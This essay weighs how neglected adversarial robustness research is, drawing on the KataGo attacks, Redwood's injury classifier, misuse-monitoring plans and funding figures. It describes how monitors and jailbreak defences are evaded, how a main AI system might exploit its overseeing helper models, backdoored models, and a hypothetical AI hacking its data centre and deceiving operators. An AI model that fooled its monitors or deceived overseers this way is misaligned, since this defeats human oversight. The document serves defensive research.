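*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules of a contest. A defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker sees the whole model and may send it any picture. The attacker breaks the defence by finding one picture that a panel of people unanimously call a bird and the model confidently calls a bicycle, or the reverse. The model may abstain as often as it likes under attack, but it has to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to last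 90 days would win half of the prize money, and successful attackers would share the rest.

Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart and ordinary models already do so perfectly on unaltered test pictures. A failure would therefore be due to the attack rather than the difficulty of the task.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two of which made small changes to pixels. An undefended network scored 1.6% and 4% against those two, according to the contest's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three, and according to the page the organisers were preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to its index entry on Good First Issue, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*.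 The contest probably stalled before any defence faced an unrestricted attacker. Brown and colleagues had expected defences tailored to the fixed attacks to do well in the warm-up without generalising, so the perfect score is weak evidence of progress against unrestricted attacks.

### Exceptions named by people who call the field crowded

Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness their lowest rating for neglectedness, but they thought some parts of it were neglected. Academics rarely studied the robustness of large-scale systems because they lacked the computing power. They also thought that researchers had paid too little attention to attacks that the defender cannot specify in advance, and to attackers with large budgets. They listed the main field's neglect of unforeseen attacks and large distortions among the criticisms of the area. A defence against future AI systems would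 have to deal with both, since nobody can list the methods that a more capable optimiser will find.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* made similar exceptions a year later. It listed as underexplored:

- realistic threat models, such as unrestricted adversarial examples;
- systems that resemble transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy, for which large language models and superhuman game-players are the nearest substitutes;
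- adversarial training for limited guarantees, such as never causing a catastrophe.

A limited guarantee may be much easier to achieve than full robustness. FAR AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns 1 point for reaching the destination, minus 10 for crashing, and, because of a flaw, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker can use the stickers to waste the passenger's time but cannot raise the reward for crashing. A researcher who cares only about crashes can leave that flaw alone, although it would count as a failure on an ordinary robustness benchmark.

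The document's first footnote says that the community focused on existential risk had given adversarial robustness comparatively little attention, so the wider field might still have neglected areas that matter for existential risk. It again gives unrestricted adversarial examples as an instance. This is a cautious inference from who had studied the subject, and no count of papers supports it. Still, two groups that considered the field crowded both made exceptions for unusual attacks and for large, capable systems. Those exceptions date from 2022 and 2023, and many more people have since begun to study attacks on language models.

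### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tried to use adversarial training to obtain a limited guarantee, in a project Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting system, which reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth that must not introduce an injury to any character. One language model proposes sentences, and a second, trained as a classifier, blocks those that might describe an injury. An injury that got past the classifier represented a catastrophe. The team chose injuries because contractors can recognise them without special training.

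Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

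They also set a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human judges rated the sentences that passed about as highly as unfiltered ones, since the first model could replace a blocked sentence with a new one.

Adversarial training doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. It made no measurable difference on passages that nobody had attacked. Each version of the classifier, including the one without adversarial training, missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages. The strict threshold had already removed nearly all the ordinary failures, and the test was too small to detect further improvement.

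Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the tone of the first announcement had been too positive. The classifier still had serious failures. One team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to construct a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

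Redwood Research blamed several of its own choices. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been cut the day before. The attacks therefore gave the classifier few blatant injuries to learn from. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks. Because better execution might have produced a better result, it did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work.

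The project by Ziegler and colleagues is mixed evidence on whether safety motives lead to different research. They contrasted their work with most image research, which uses norm-bounded perturbations, and cited the bird-or-bicycle contest as a precedent for allowing any input. Their aim, a system that almost never fails in one specified way, was also unusual. But their method was less distinctive, and they described it as closest to work by Dinan and colleagues, who had already had people attack a classifier for offensive speech in order to improve it.

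### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it to find out whether a system that performs very well on average also performs well in the worst case. According to FAR AI, where several of the team worked, safety researchers had often assumed that systems would become robust on their own as they grew more capable. Go was a demanding test of that assumption because programs such as KataGo train throughout against an opponent, themselves, and look many moves ahead before each move.

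The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary opponent who can only place stones or pass. During training it can also run KataGo's neural network on positions and see the output, but it can't see the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a program from scratch by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to the full KataGo, so they started it against early versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

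Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without lookahead, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo had. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon and trained a new attacker against the patched version. The new attacker exploited an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger.

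This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Deeper search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacking programs were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs, so Wang and colleagues could tell that they had found a flaw in KataGo rather than trained a stronger program with less computing power. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs.

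FAR AI later said that the result "casts doubt" on the hope that systems become robust once they reach human level. It also gave reasons for caution. Results in Go may not carry over to other settings. Without adaptation, the attacker won only about 3% of games against two other superhuman programs, although that is better than human professionals manage. KataGo was also known to be bad at positions that require careful counting, so the failure may be a gap in its competence that a more general system would not have.

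KataGo's developer responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games it played against itself began from such positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new variants. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new attackers, which beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One attacker won 91% of its games against the 2023 network when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It repeatedly induced KataGo to give away two stones, without using circular groups. This worked less well than the cyclic attack when KataGo searched deeply, but a human expert could reproduce the attacks. The defence had prepared KataGo only for known positions, and this was the kind of unforeseen attack that Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field neglected.

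The KataGo work produced a much clearer result than the injury classifier, but other researchers were doing similar work at the same time. Wang and colleagues mention two concurrent projects, one of them by Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The DeepMind team used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero, another Go program, and won 90% of games when the program played without lookahead and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. Without Wang and colleagues, the field would still have learned in 2022 that attackers can beat very strong Go programs. Their own contribution was to show that the weakness survives extremely deep search, release code for an attack on a public program, and give its developer something specific to fix.

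### Redirecting other researchers

A small group could matter far more than its size suggests if it changed what other people work on. In the earlier example, one field has 5,000 people and a separate problem has 50. Suppose one researcher persuades 1% of the large field to move to the small problem, doubling the number of people there. Under the logarithmic rule, the doubling is worth $k \ln 2 \approx 0.69k$, while the large field loses about $0.01k$. Joining the small problem directly would have been worth $k/50 = 0.02k$, so this researcher does about 34 times as much good by persuading others. Someone who spends a whole career on persuasion needs to redirect only about one other career to do as much good as they would by working on the problem directly.

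The calculation credits the persuader with everything the 50 people go on to do. If they would have moved two years later anyway, the persuader should get credit only for their work in those two years. The calculation also assumes that they move to a better problem.

The field's history shows that a few researchers can redirect many others. Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed the norm limit as a toy problem, and dozens of teams adopted it. Gilmer and colleagues took this as evidence that clear, measurable rules encourage other researchers to follow. However, the rules also spread well beyond the situations they suited. KataGo is a smaller and more encouraging case. One attack led a developer to change how the program trained and led players to search for more weaknesses. But the developer and players were working on one program, and it is harder to tell whether researchers elsewhere changed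 direction.

Deliberate attempts to redirect the image field have a poor record. The bird-or-bicycle contest had well-known organisers, prize money and public code, but it seems to have stopped at the warm-up. In 2022, four years after Gilmer's critique, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that most adversarial training for images still studied norm-bounded perturbations. FAR AI still listed unrestricted attacks as underexplored in 2023. Unrestricted attacks need human judges, which probably made them unattractive to researchers who could score work on norm-bounded perturbations automatically. If so, building a cheap and reliable way to score a neglected problem may do more to redirect the field than arguing that the problem is important.

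Funders can also pay researchers to change direction. Open Philanthropy recommended \$330,000 over three years for Dawn Song at UC Berkeley to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". A second grant, of \$265,000 over three years, supported Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz for the same stated purpose, and a third, of \$330,792, supported Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford. Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, investigated all three grants, two of them with a colleague. Tsipras had co-authored Mądry's 2017 paper, so at least some of the money went to people already in the field. Such a grant redirects research only if the recipient does work they would not otherwise have done, and the stated purpose is not enough to establish that.

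Better evidence would come from comparing how such recipients' publications changed after their grants with how those of similar researchers without grants changed over the same period. For a project like the KataGo attack, one could count the later papers by outsiders that adopted its threat model and cited the attack as their reason. If outsiders took up a topic before it began to cost companies money, safety researchers are more likely to have brought them in. Jailbreak research grew alongside commercial chatbots, so its growth alone cannot show who deserves the credit.

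### Whether motive matters

One might object that none of this depends on motive, since the formula for marginal value doesn't include why a person does the work. A paper on unrestricted attacks is equally valuable whether its author is worried about human extinction or seeking a permanent job. A safety-motivated researcher who writes one more defence against small perturbations adds no more than anyone else would.

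The objection is right about finished work. People can also reach the neglected topics by other routes. Gilmer and colleagues argued from ordinary computer security, and security researchers had studied realistic attacks on spam filters long before. So researchers don't need a safety motive to choose a neglected threat, and having one doesn't guarantee that they will.

But funders and advisers have to judge people before the work exists, and then motive is useful evidence about what someone will choose. Motive still matters after the topic is chosen, because a topic leaves many decisions open. The injury classifier was a small model that often failed because it did not understand the story. A team that only wanted a good filter would probably have switched to a much bigger model, which could have improved the scores, but Redwood Research thought this would teach it little about alignment.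 The catastrophes it feared involve skilled behaviour, such as an AI system hacking into its own data centre and feeding false information to the operators, and a system too incompetent to do this is not dangerous in the relevant way. Redwood therefore proposed redesigning the task so that only a capable model could fail at it.

Motive may also affect how long people keep working on a topic. Someone who chose it because it was neglected has a reason to leave when others take it up, whereas having built a reputation on it would encourage a researcher to stay.

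## The view that safety should not depend on robust models

A third position is that other safeguards around models can prevent the harm even if the models stay easy to exploit. This would make robustness research less important, not less neglected. Suppose perfect robustness would prevent 100 units of expected harm, but other safeguards would prevent 90 of them anyway. Robustness research could then prevent only the remaining 10, so each researcher would add a tenth as much, whether the field has 50 people or 5,000. The argument therefore applies even to researchers who work on neglected parts of the field.

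### Fault-tolerant alignment

FAR AI made a version of the argument in its 2023 document on vulnerable machine-learning systems. It compared robustness research to fixing a program's security holes, and fault-tolerant alignment to restricting the program's permissions so that a hole does less damage. Someone still has to secure a small trusted core, but that is easier than securing everything.

The alignment plans that worried FAR AI use helper models to train or check a main system. The main system might exploit a helper, for example by producing bad answers that the helper approves. FAR AI rated this risk as high where the main system trains on the helper's scores, and as low to medium where the helper only inspects the main system, because training then doesn't directly reward the main system for fooling the helper.

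Developers can therefore isolate helpers that only inspect, by denying the main system access to them and keeping their findings out of its training. They can also use several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that tests behaviour and another that examines the network's internals, so that one may still detect a problem if another fails. Similar helpers would add less protection, because an attack that works on one model often works on others.

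A helper that supplies training scores can't be isolated so thoroughly, so FAR AI suggests limiting how hard the main system optimises against the scores. Developers could first train the system to imitate people, which gives it little incentive to exploit anything but limits it to roughly human performance. They could then decide how much further training to risk. One method is to draw $N$ answers from the imitating model and keep the one with the highest score. When $N$ is 1 the score has no influence, and as $N$ grows the method becomes more likely to pick an answer that the helper overrates. A large $N$ also takes too much compute. FAR AI also suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it with a corrected helper. The helper then only has to resist tricks that have already worked once.

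FAR AI considered this work highly neglected and plausibly tractable. Tractability was harder to establish than neglect because the document proposed these measures without testing them.

### Catching an attacker who needs many queries

Ryan Greenblatt applied similar reasoning to people who misuse AI. He first described it in December 2023, in a comment on O'Gara's post about robustness and misuse, and expanded it a month later in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024). His plan applies to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, so that every query passes through its systems.

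Redwood Research proposes that an AI company prevent bioterrorism by removing the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to customers who have proved their identity, for instance with a passport. Several AI monitors, built differently so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all, would rate how suspicious each query and answer is, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone the experts found seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and would report those seeking a weapon to the police.

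The monitors can be quite unreliable, because the attacker has to get past them every time and the company has to catch the attacker only once. If each dangerous query has an independent chance $p$ of detection, the chance of catching someone who needs $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Redwood Research supposes that experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries and that a competent attacker's query has only a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 queries, the experts catch the attacker with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. Other assumed values give very different results.

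| Dangerous queries needed | Caught if $p$ = 1% | Caught if $p$ = 5% | Caught if $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

The number of queries an attacker needs matters most. Redwood Research assumes at least hundreds, because it pictures a small group of non-experts who need many hours of advice to get past practical obstacles. It acknowledges that 1 to 30 queries might be enough if the model sometimes gave exceptionally good answers, but doubts that such answers would help much. If five queries were enough, the monitors would have to catch each one with a probability of about 64% to keep the overall chance of catching the attacker at 99.4%. Robustness research would also help far more in that case. Raising $p$ from 5% to 10% improves the chance of catching a five-query attacker by 18 percentage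 points, but a 100-query attacker by only about half a point.

In the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, one reader argued that attackers will need fewer queries as models become more capable. A model that surpasses human experts might make real progress on a weapon from a handful of queries. It would also attract governments, which have little reason to attack a weaker model because they can already hire human experts. Greenblatt agreed but thought this might happen only after AI had transformed the world. He made an exception for specialised systems that design drugs or viruses. He hoped a person could check every request to those systems, but still found the prospect "pretty scary".

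The formula also assumes that detections are independent. Suppose the monitors flag 10% of queries from half of all attackers and none from the other half. The average is still 5%, but the company now catches only about half of the attackers, however many queries they need. Using varied monitors and denying attackers any chance to practise are both meant to prevent this. Denying practice means that users should not learn that a query looked suspicious until the company bans them. Classifiers that immediately block jailbreaks reveal some of this information.

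Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 gets through. Redwood Research proposes setting a limit in advance. If more than three police investigations into bioweapons were open at once, the company would have to close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

Cybercrime allows more room for error. Redwood Research assumes that AI would mostly make hacking cheaper, and that limiting criminals to fewer than about 100,000 queries might be enough to keep the damage below \$100 million. However, a company can't confine programming to a separate model as it might with biology, and it may not be able to demand a passport from every customer of its main product.

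### The cost of human review

O'Gara replied that the monitors are themselves models that attackers can fool, and that the less robust they are, the more queries humans must read. He first estimated the cost of having humans read every query, with no automated monitors. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, reading them all takes 75 minutes. That costs \$6.25 a month at a wage of \$5 an hour and \$18.75 at \$15 an hour, while ChatGPT Plus then cost \$20 a month. For a service the size of Google Search, with about three trillion searches a year, O'Gara estimated the cost at \$30 billion, roughly two-thirds of his estimate of the search business's profit.

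Greenblatt had proposed reading only between 0.01% and 1% of queries. At 0.1%, O'Gara's highest figure drops to about two cents a month. Expert review would cost more. A biologist paid \$100 an hour who spent ten minutes on each suspicious query would cost about \$5 per user per month at 0.1% and \$50 at 1%. Redwood Research suggests charging perhaps five times the normal price for the biology model, partly to cover such costs.

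The saving depends on how well the monitors rank dangerous queries. O'Gara pointed out that attacks on detection systems often succeed in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Greenblatt answered that a 50% success rate would be fine because the plan needs to catch only one query in 20. He said the higher rates probably came from testers who could keep trying, and O'Gara confirmed this for the paper he had cited. O'Gara added that others had achieved similar rates against models such as Claude, which had several layers of defence, but that as far as he knew nobody had tested a system that also banned people. He thought the monitors of the time could probably catch the required 5%, though defence might become harder as models began to handle images. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's answer.

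By the end they agreed that more robust monitors would help considerably, and disagreed mainly about whether the plan could work without them. In the example with the biologist, monitors good enough to cut the reviewed share from 1% to 0.1% would save \$45 per user per month. A company has an obvious reason to pay for that improvement, which makes displacement more likely.

False alarms can also drive away customers. Another commenter on the full post imagined a biology student working on vaccines who is banned for asking legitimate questions that look alarming. The student might then pay more for a rival model with weaker safeguards. A company that monitors carefully could therefore lose business to one that doesn't, unless all companies must meet the same standard.

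### Treating a ban as a delay

For the calculation, Greenblatt assumes that detection ends the attempt. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a ban as a delay and try to measure how long it lasts. In their proposed test, a developer pays skilled testers to get harmful requests answered and records how long they take. For each ban the testers would have received, the developer adds time to their score instead of banning them, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A second team measures how much time a ban should add, given the developer's identity checks.

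The developer then estimates the yearly harm from

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage if one succeeds, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards work by stretching $p(t)$ out. If a novice would need ten days to make 100 requests of an unprotected model, and the safeguards add 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only on day 50. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that people give up before then. The risk that the model adds is the difference between $R$ with the protected model and $R$ with no AI model available.

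In this framework, a day of delay from a more robust model is worth as much as a day of delay from a stricter identity check. Robustness research therefore competes with dull administrative work that may be much cheaper. With Greenblatt's figures, someone making 100 queries would be detected five times on average. If getting around a ban takes an hour, those five detections hardly matter, but if it takes a month, they add five months.

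Clymer and colleagues designed the method to address misuse by novices with less than \$30,000, and they warn that it can't easily justify a system as safe if a few requests can cause great harm. The method requires the developer to repair weakened safeguards, or restrict access, within a month. In one of their simulations, risk passed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, but they chose the inputs for illustration.

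### What companies do in practice

By 2026 OpenAI was using most parts of Greenblatt's plan. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and trained staff who read the flagged conversations in context. They may ban the user, close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, they tell the police. Under the company's *Usage policies* (2026), people can also lose access for circumventing safeguards. OpenAI requires only some users to verify their identity or age, which is less than Greenblatt wanted for biology.

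A case in Canada exposed weaknesses in the later steps. In February 2026, police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company's automated system had detected the suspect's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. After the police named the suspect, OpenAI found a second account that its system for spotting returning users had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under its revised rules.

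The monitor worked in June 2025, and a more robust model would not have changed the decision about the police or exposed the second account. The case supports the view that some of the most useful work is outside robustness. It also suggests that catching someone once is not enough.

Account controls can fail badly against a well-funded opponent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because requests made for copying can look harmless and the companies had far more money than the novices in Greenblatt's scenario. But a plan that relies on bans needs much stricter identity checks than those these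 companies got past.

A single company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after earlier enforcement and seemed to be writing prompts for other companies' models. A later report with the same title again found people using different models at different stages of their work. Dangerous queries sent to another company aren't part of the $n$ that OpenAI can monitor, and an OpenAI ban doesn't stop them.

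None of these accounts gives the chance of catching one dangerous query from a competent attacker, which is the most important figure for Greenblatt's calculation. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The number could rise because monitoring improved, more people planned violence, or staff lowered the threshold for a referral. It also leaves out everyone the monitors missed. Redwood Research proposed a more informative test, in which several teams of biology and AI experts would each attempt about 50 varied dangerous queries and the company would see whether it caught them.

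### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards require a company that can monitor its users. One commenter who tested models for bioweapons risk told Greenblatt that openly released models were "the hard part" of the problem. Greenblatt agreed that his plan does not cover them, and proposed preventing the release of models that make such weapons much easier to build. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that monitoring, auditing and revoking access all stop working once people can run a model on their own computers. Robustness to jailbreaks also gives limited protection for open models, since people who have a model can retrain it. Open release therefore weakens Greenblatt's plan but does little to strengthen the case for robustness research.

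For models that stay on company servers, Greenblatt's plan still leaves work for people with robustness skills. Redwood Research wants researchers to test such monitoring systems by attacking them. Unlike the usual white-box attacker, the attacker in those tests would get few attempts and little feedback, and would lose access when caught. A researcher who accepts Greenblatt's argument could therefore stay in the field and study this threat model instead.

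## How much work and money there is, and what it is aimed at

Together, the number of papers, the money spent and the number of people working on adversarial robustness give a rough idea of how crowded the field is and which attacks researchers study.

### Counting papers

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, kept the best-known list of papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019, when he last updated an accompanying guide for newcomers (Carlini 2018), and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announces a continuation, which had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, 226 of them from August. Together the two lists hold about 16,500 papers.

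Carlini's list grew by about 180 papers a month on average between 2019 and 2025, and the continuation has grown by about 245 a month. It grew by 220 in July 2026 and 226 in August, so the monthly rate may have levelled off.

Waseda University selects papers for its list with a filter trained on Carlini's entries. The filter scores each paper from 0 to 100% based on its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and papers that score at least 40% go on the list. On papers held back from training, the filter would score a random paper from Carlini's list higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

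That test used only papers from Carlini's period. A newer paper on the same subject can score low because its vocabulary is different. This seems to be happening to papers about language models, which make up only 5 of the 40 August papers that scored 90% or more, but 31 of the 55 that scored below 50%. A lower cut-off would probably include many more of them.

The filter also seems to include some papers that have little to do with adversarial examples. Judging by their titles, one August paper is about generating better images and another is about a mathematical game of allocating defences. Lists of public papers also leave out work that companies don't publish.

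The rule for marginal value depends on the number of people in the field, which we can estimate from the number of papers. The continuation is growing by about 2,900 papers a year. If each paper takes between half a year and a full year of one person's time, that is the work of about 1,500 to 2,900 full-time researchers. The time per paper is a guess, but any reasonable version of this calculation gives a large field, and this estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the 5,000 people in the earlier hypothetical example.

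### One month of papers by target

Waseda University doesn't divide its list by target. A rough tally of the 226 August papers, going only by their titles, gives these numbers:

| Target | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, agents and text | 94 | 42% |
| Images | 52 | 23% |
| Vehicles and robots | 17 | 8% |
| Reward models | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 63 | 28% |

"Other" includes malware detectors, network security, speech, theory, and systems that many devices train together. The boundaries between categories are uncertain. A picture that fools a model which reads both images and text could count under images or language models, and many of the theory papers probably use images in their experiments. But the list has more papers on language models than on images, even though it undercounts the language model papers. In 2018 Gilmer complained that researchers kept working on defenses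 against tiny changes to photographs, but that no longer describes most of the field.

Of the 94 papers on language, roughly 25 are about whether a model refuses harmful requests, the topic closest to catastrophic misuse. About 45 cover attacks on agents, on their memory and add-ons, or on the documents a model looks up before answering. Most of the rest deal with systems that moderate content, detect AI-written text or handle code.

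Some of this work is very close to what safety-motivated researchers want. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an August paper on Waseda University's list, is about attackers who split a harmful task among accounts that a company cannot link. Greenblatt's plan for catching misusers is vulnerable to this attack.

The count of zero for reward models may be too low, because the filter may have scored relevant papers below 40%. It was trained on older papers about adversarial examples, which would have included few uses of "reward hacking" and "overoptimisation", the terms that people who study reward models usually use. The zero still suggests that researchers who think of their subject as adversarial examples seldom target reward models.

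### Defence and intelligence programmes

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the programme was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers also released a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, and a dataset for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors.

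The threats were mostly military versions of the classic ones. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, a DARPA official describes noise added to sensor data and a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested \$10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA says it has invested more than \$2 billion in AI since 2018, but that money went to AI for national security in general, so it doesn't belong in a total for robustness.

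DARPA's newer programme, SABER, pays people to attack military AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says the programme is needed because researchers had shown many attacks in simulations and tidy test settings, but nobody had demonstrated them in operational ones. The programme will build a team to attack autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with a series of exercises. The software company Kitware (2026) won \$4 million over two years to develop physical attacks and help with the field tests.

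SABER addresses part of Gilmer's criticism, because its attackers must work under real battlefield constraints. But it shifts effort towards vehicles and aircraft, and research on hiding tanks from drones will do little to stop a language model from helping someone make a pathogen.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work that is closer to the concerns of safety researchers. Its TrojAI programme studied trojans, also called backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's history. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. Work on large language models began after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023.

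Trojans differ from ordinary adversarial examples in that the attacker has tampered with the model as well as choosing the input. They matter for catastrophic risk partly because a model with a trojan resembles one that has learned to behave badly only in rare circumstances. Both models pass ordinary tests, so exposing the bad behaviour requires finding an input that triggers it.

### Commercial security

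Companies spend far more than these programmes. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases of AI-security startups by larger security companies in the 18 months to late 2025. Forrester puts the total at more than \$2.0 billion, though the individual prices it lists, several of which are estimates, add up to about \$2.5 billion. The largest purchase was Palo Alto Networks' of Protect AI, which Forrester prices at \$650 million. Palo Alto Networks disclosed no price, but SecurityWeek cites an Israeli press estimate of \$650–700 million and notes that investors had valued Protect AI at \$400 million in August 2024.

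In 2026 much of the new money went to companies that protect AI agents:

- Straiker raised \$64 million in June to test and protect businesses' agents, according to Dina (2026), in *Straiker raises \$64M to secure enterprise AI agents*.
- Zenity raised \$125 million in August for a similar purpose, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags \$125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026).
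- HiddenLayer raised \$100 million in September, partly to secure agents that write code, according to Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises \$100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.
- AIR Security announced \$50 million the same day. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With \$50 Million*, describes a firewall that checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.
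- Rein Security raised \$25 million in October, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises \$25M to rein in insecure AI agents*.

These five rounds raised \$364 million in just over three months. AI developers are also buying such companies. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to acquire Promptfoo, whose software helps large businesses find security problems in AI models during development, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

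At most part of this money pays for research. The price of an acquisition goes to the startup's previous owners, and it pays for customers and a finished product as well as expertise. A funding round usually has to last years and cover sales staff and ordinary engineering. If a tenth of the \$364 million paid for research on attacks and defences, that would be about \$36 million, which is still a lot by the standards of safety funders.

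Most of this research is for the businesses that buy the products. A bank wants to keep its agent from leaking customer records or following instructions in a fraudulent email. It gains almost nothing from making the underlying model refuse to help a stranger with a biological weapon, because that stranger would never use the bank's system. Commercial spending is therefore a strong reason to expect displacement in work on prompt injection, but a much weaker one in work on catastrophic misuse. The companies that build the models have more reason to care about catastrophic misuse, since it happens on their own services.

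### What safety funders pay for

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who funds AI safety, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about \$400 million in 2025 and an expected \$1 billion in 2026. All the listed funders together total more than \$500 million in 2025 and almost \$1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the amounts are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals also cover policy, training and every kind of technical research, so only a fraction goes to robustness.

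Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) gives a better idea of that fraction. Before it became Coefficient Giving, the funder expected to spend about \$40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Five of them came under the heading of adversarial machine learning:

- jailbreaks, and other inputs that make language-model agents pursue aims their developers tried to prevent;
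- tests of whether misaligned AI systems could get around the people and monitors overseeing them;
- backdoors and other stress tests of alignment methods;
- alternatives to adversarial training;
- methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Open Philanthropy marked the first four as favourites. If it had divided the money equally among the 21 areas, these five would have received about \$9.5 million, but it never promised to do that, and some of the work on this list isn't robustness research in the usual sense. All five areas concern language models or systems that contain them, and none involves small changes to photographs.

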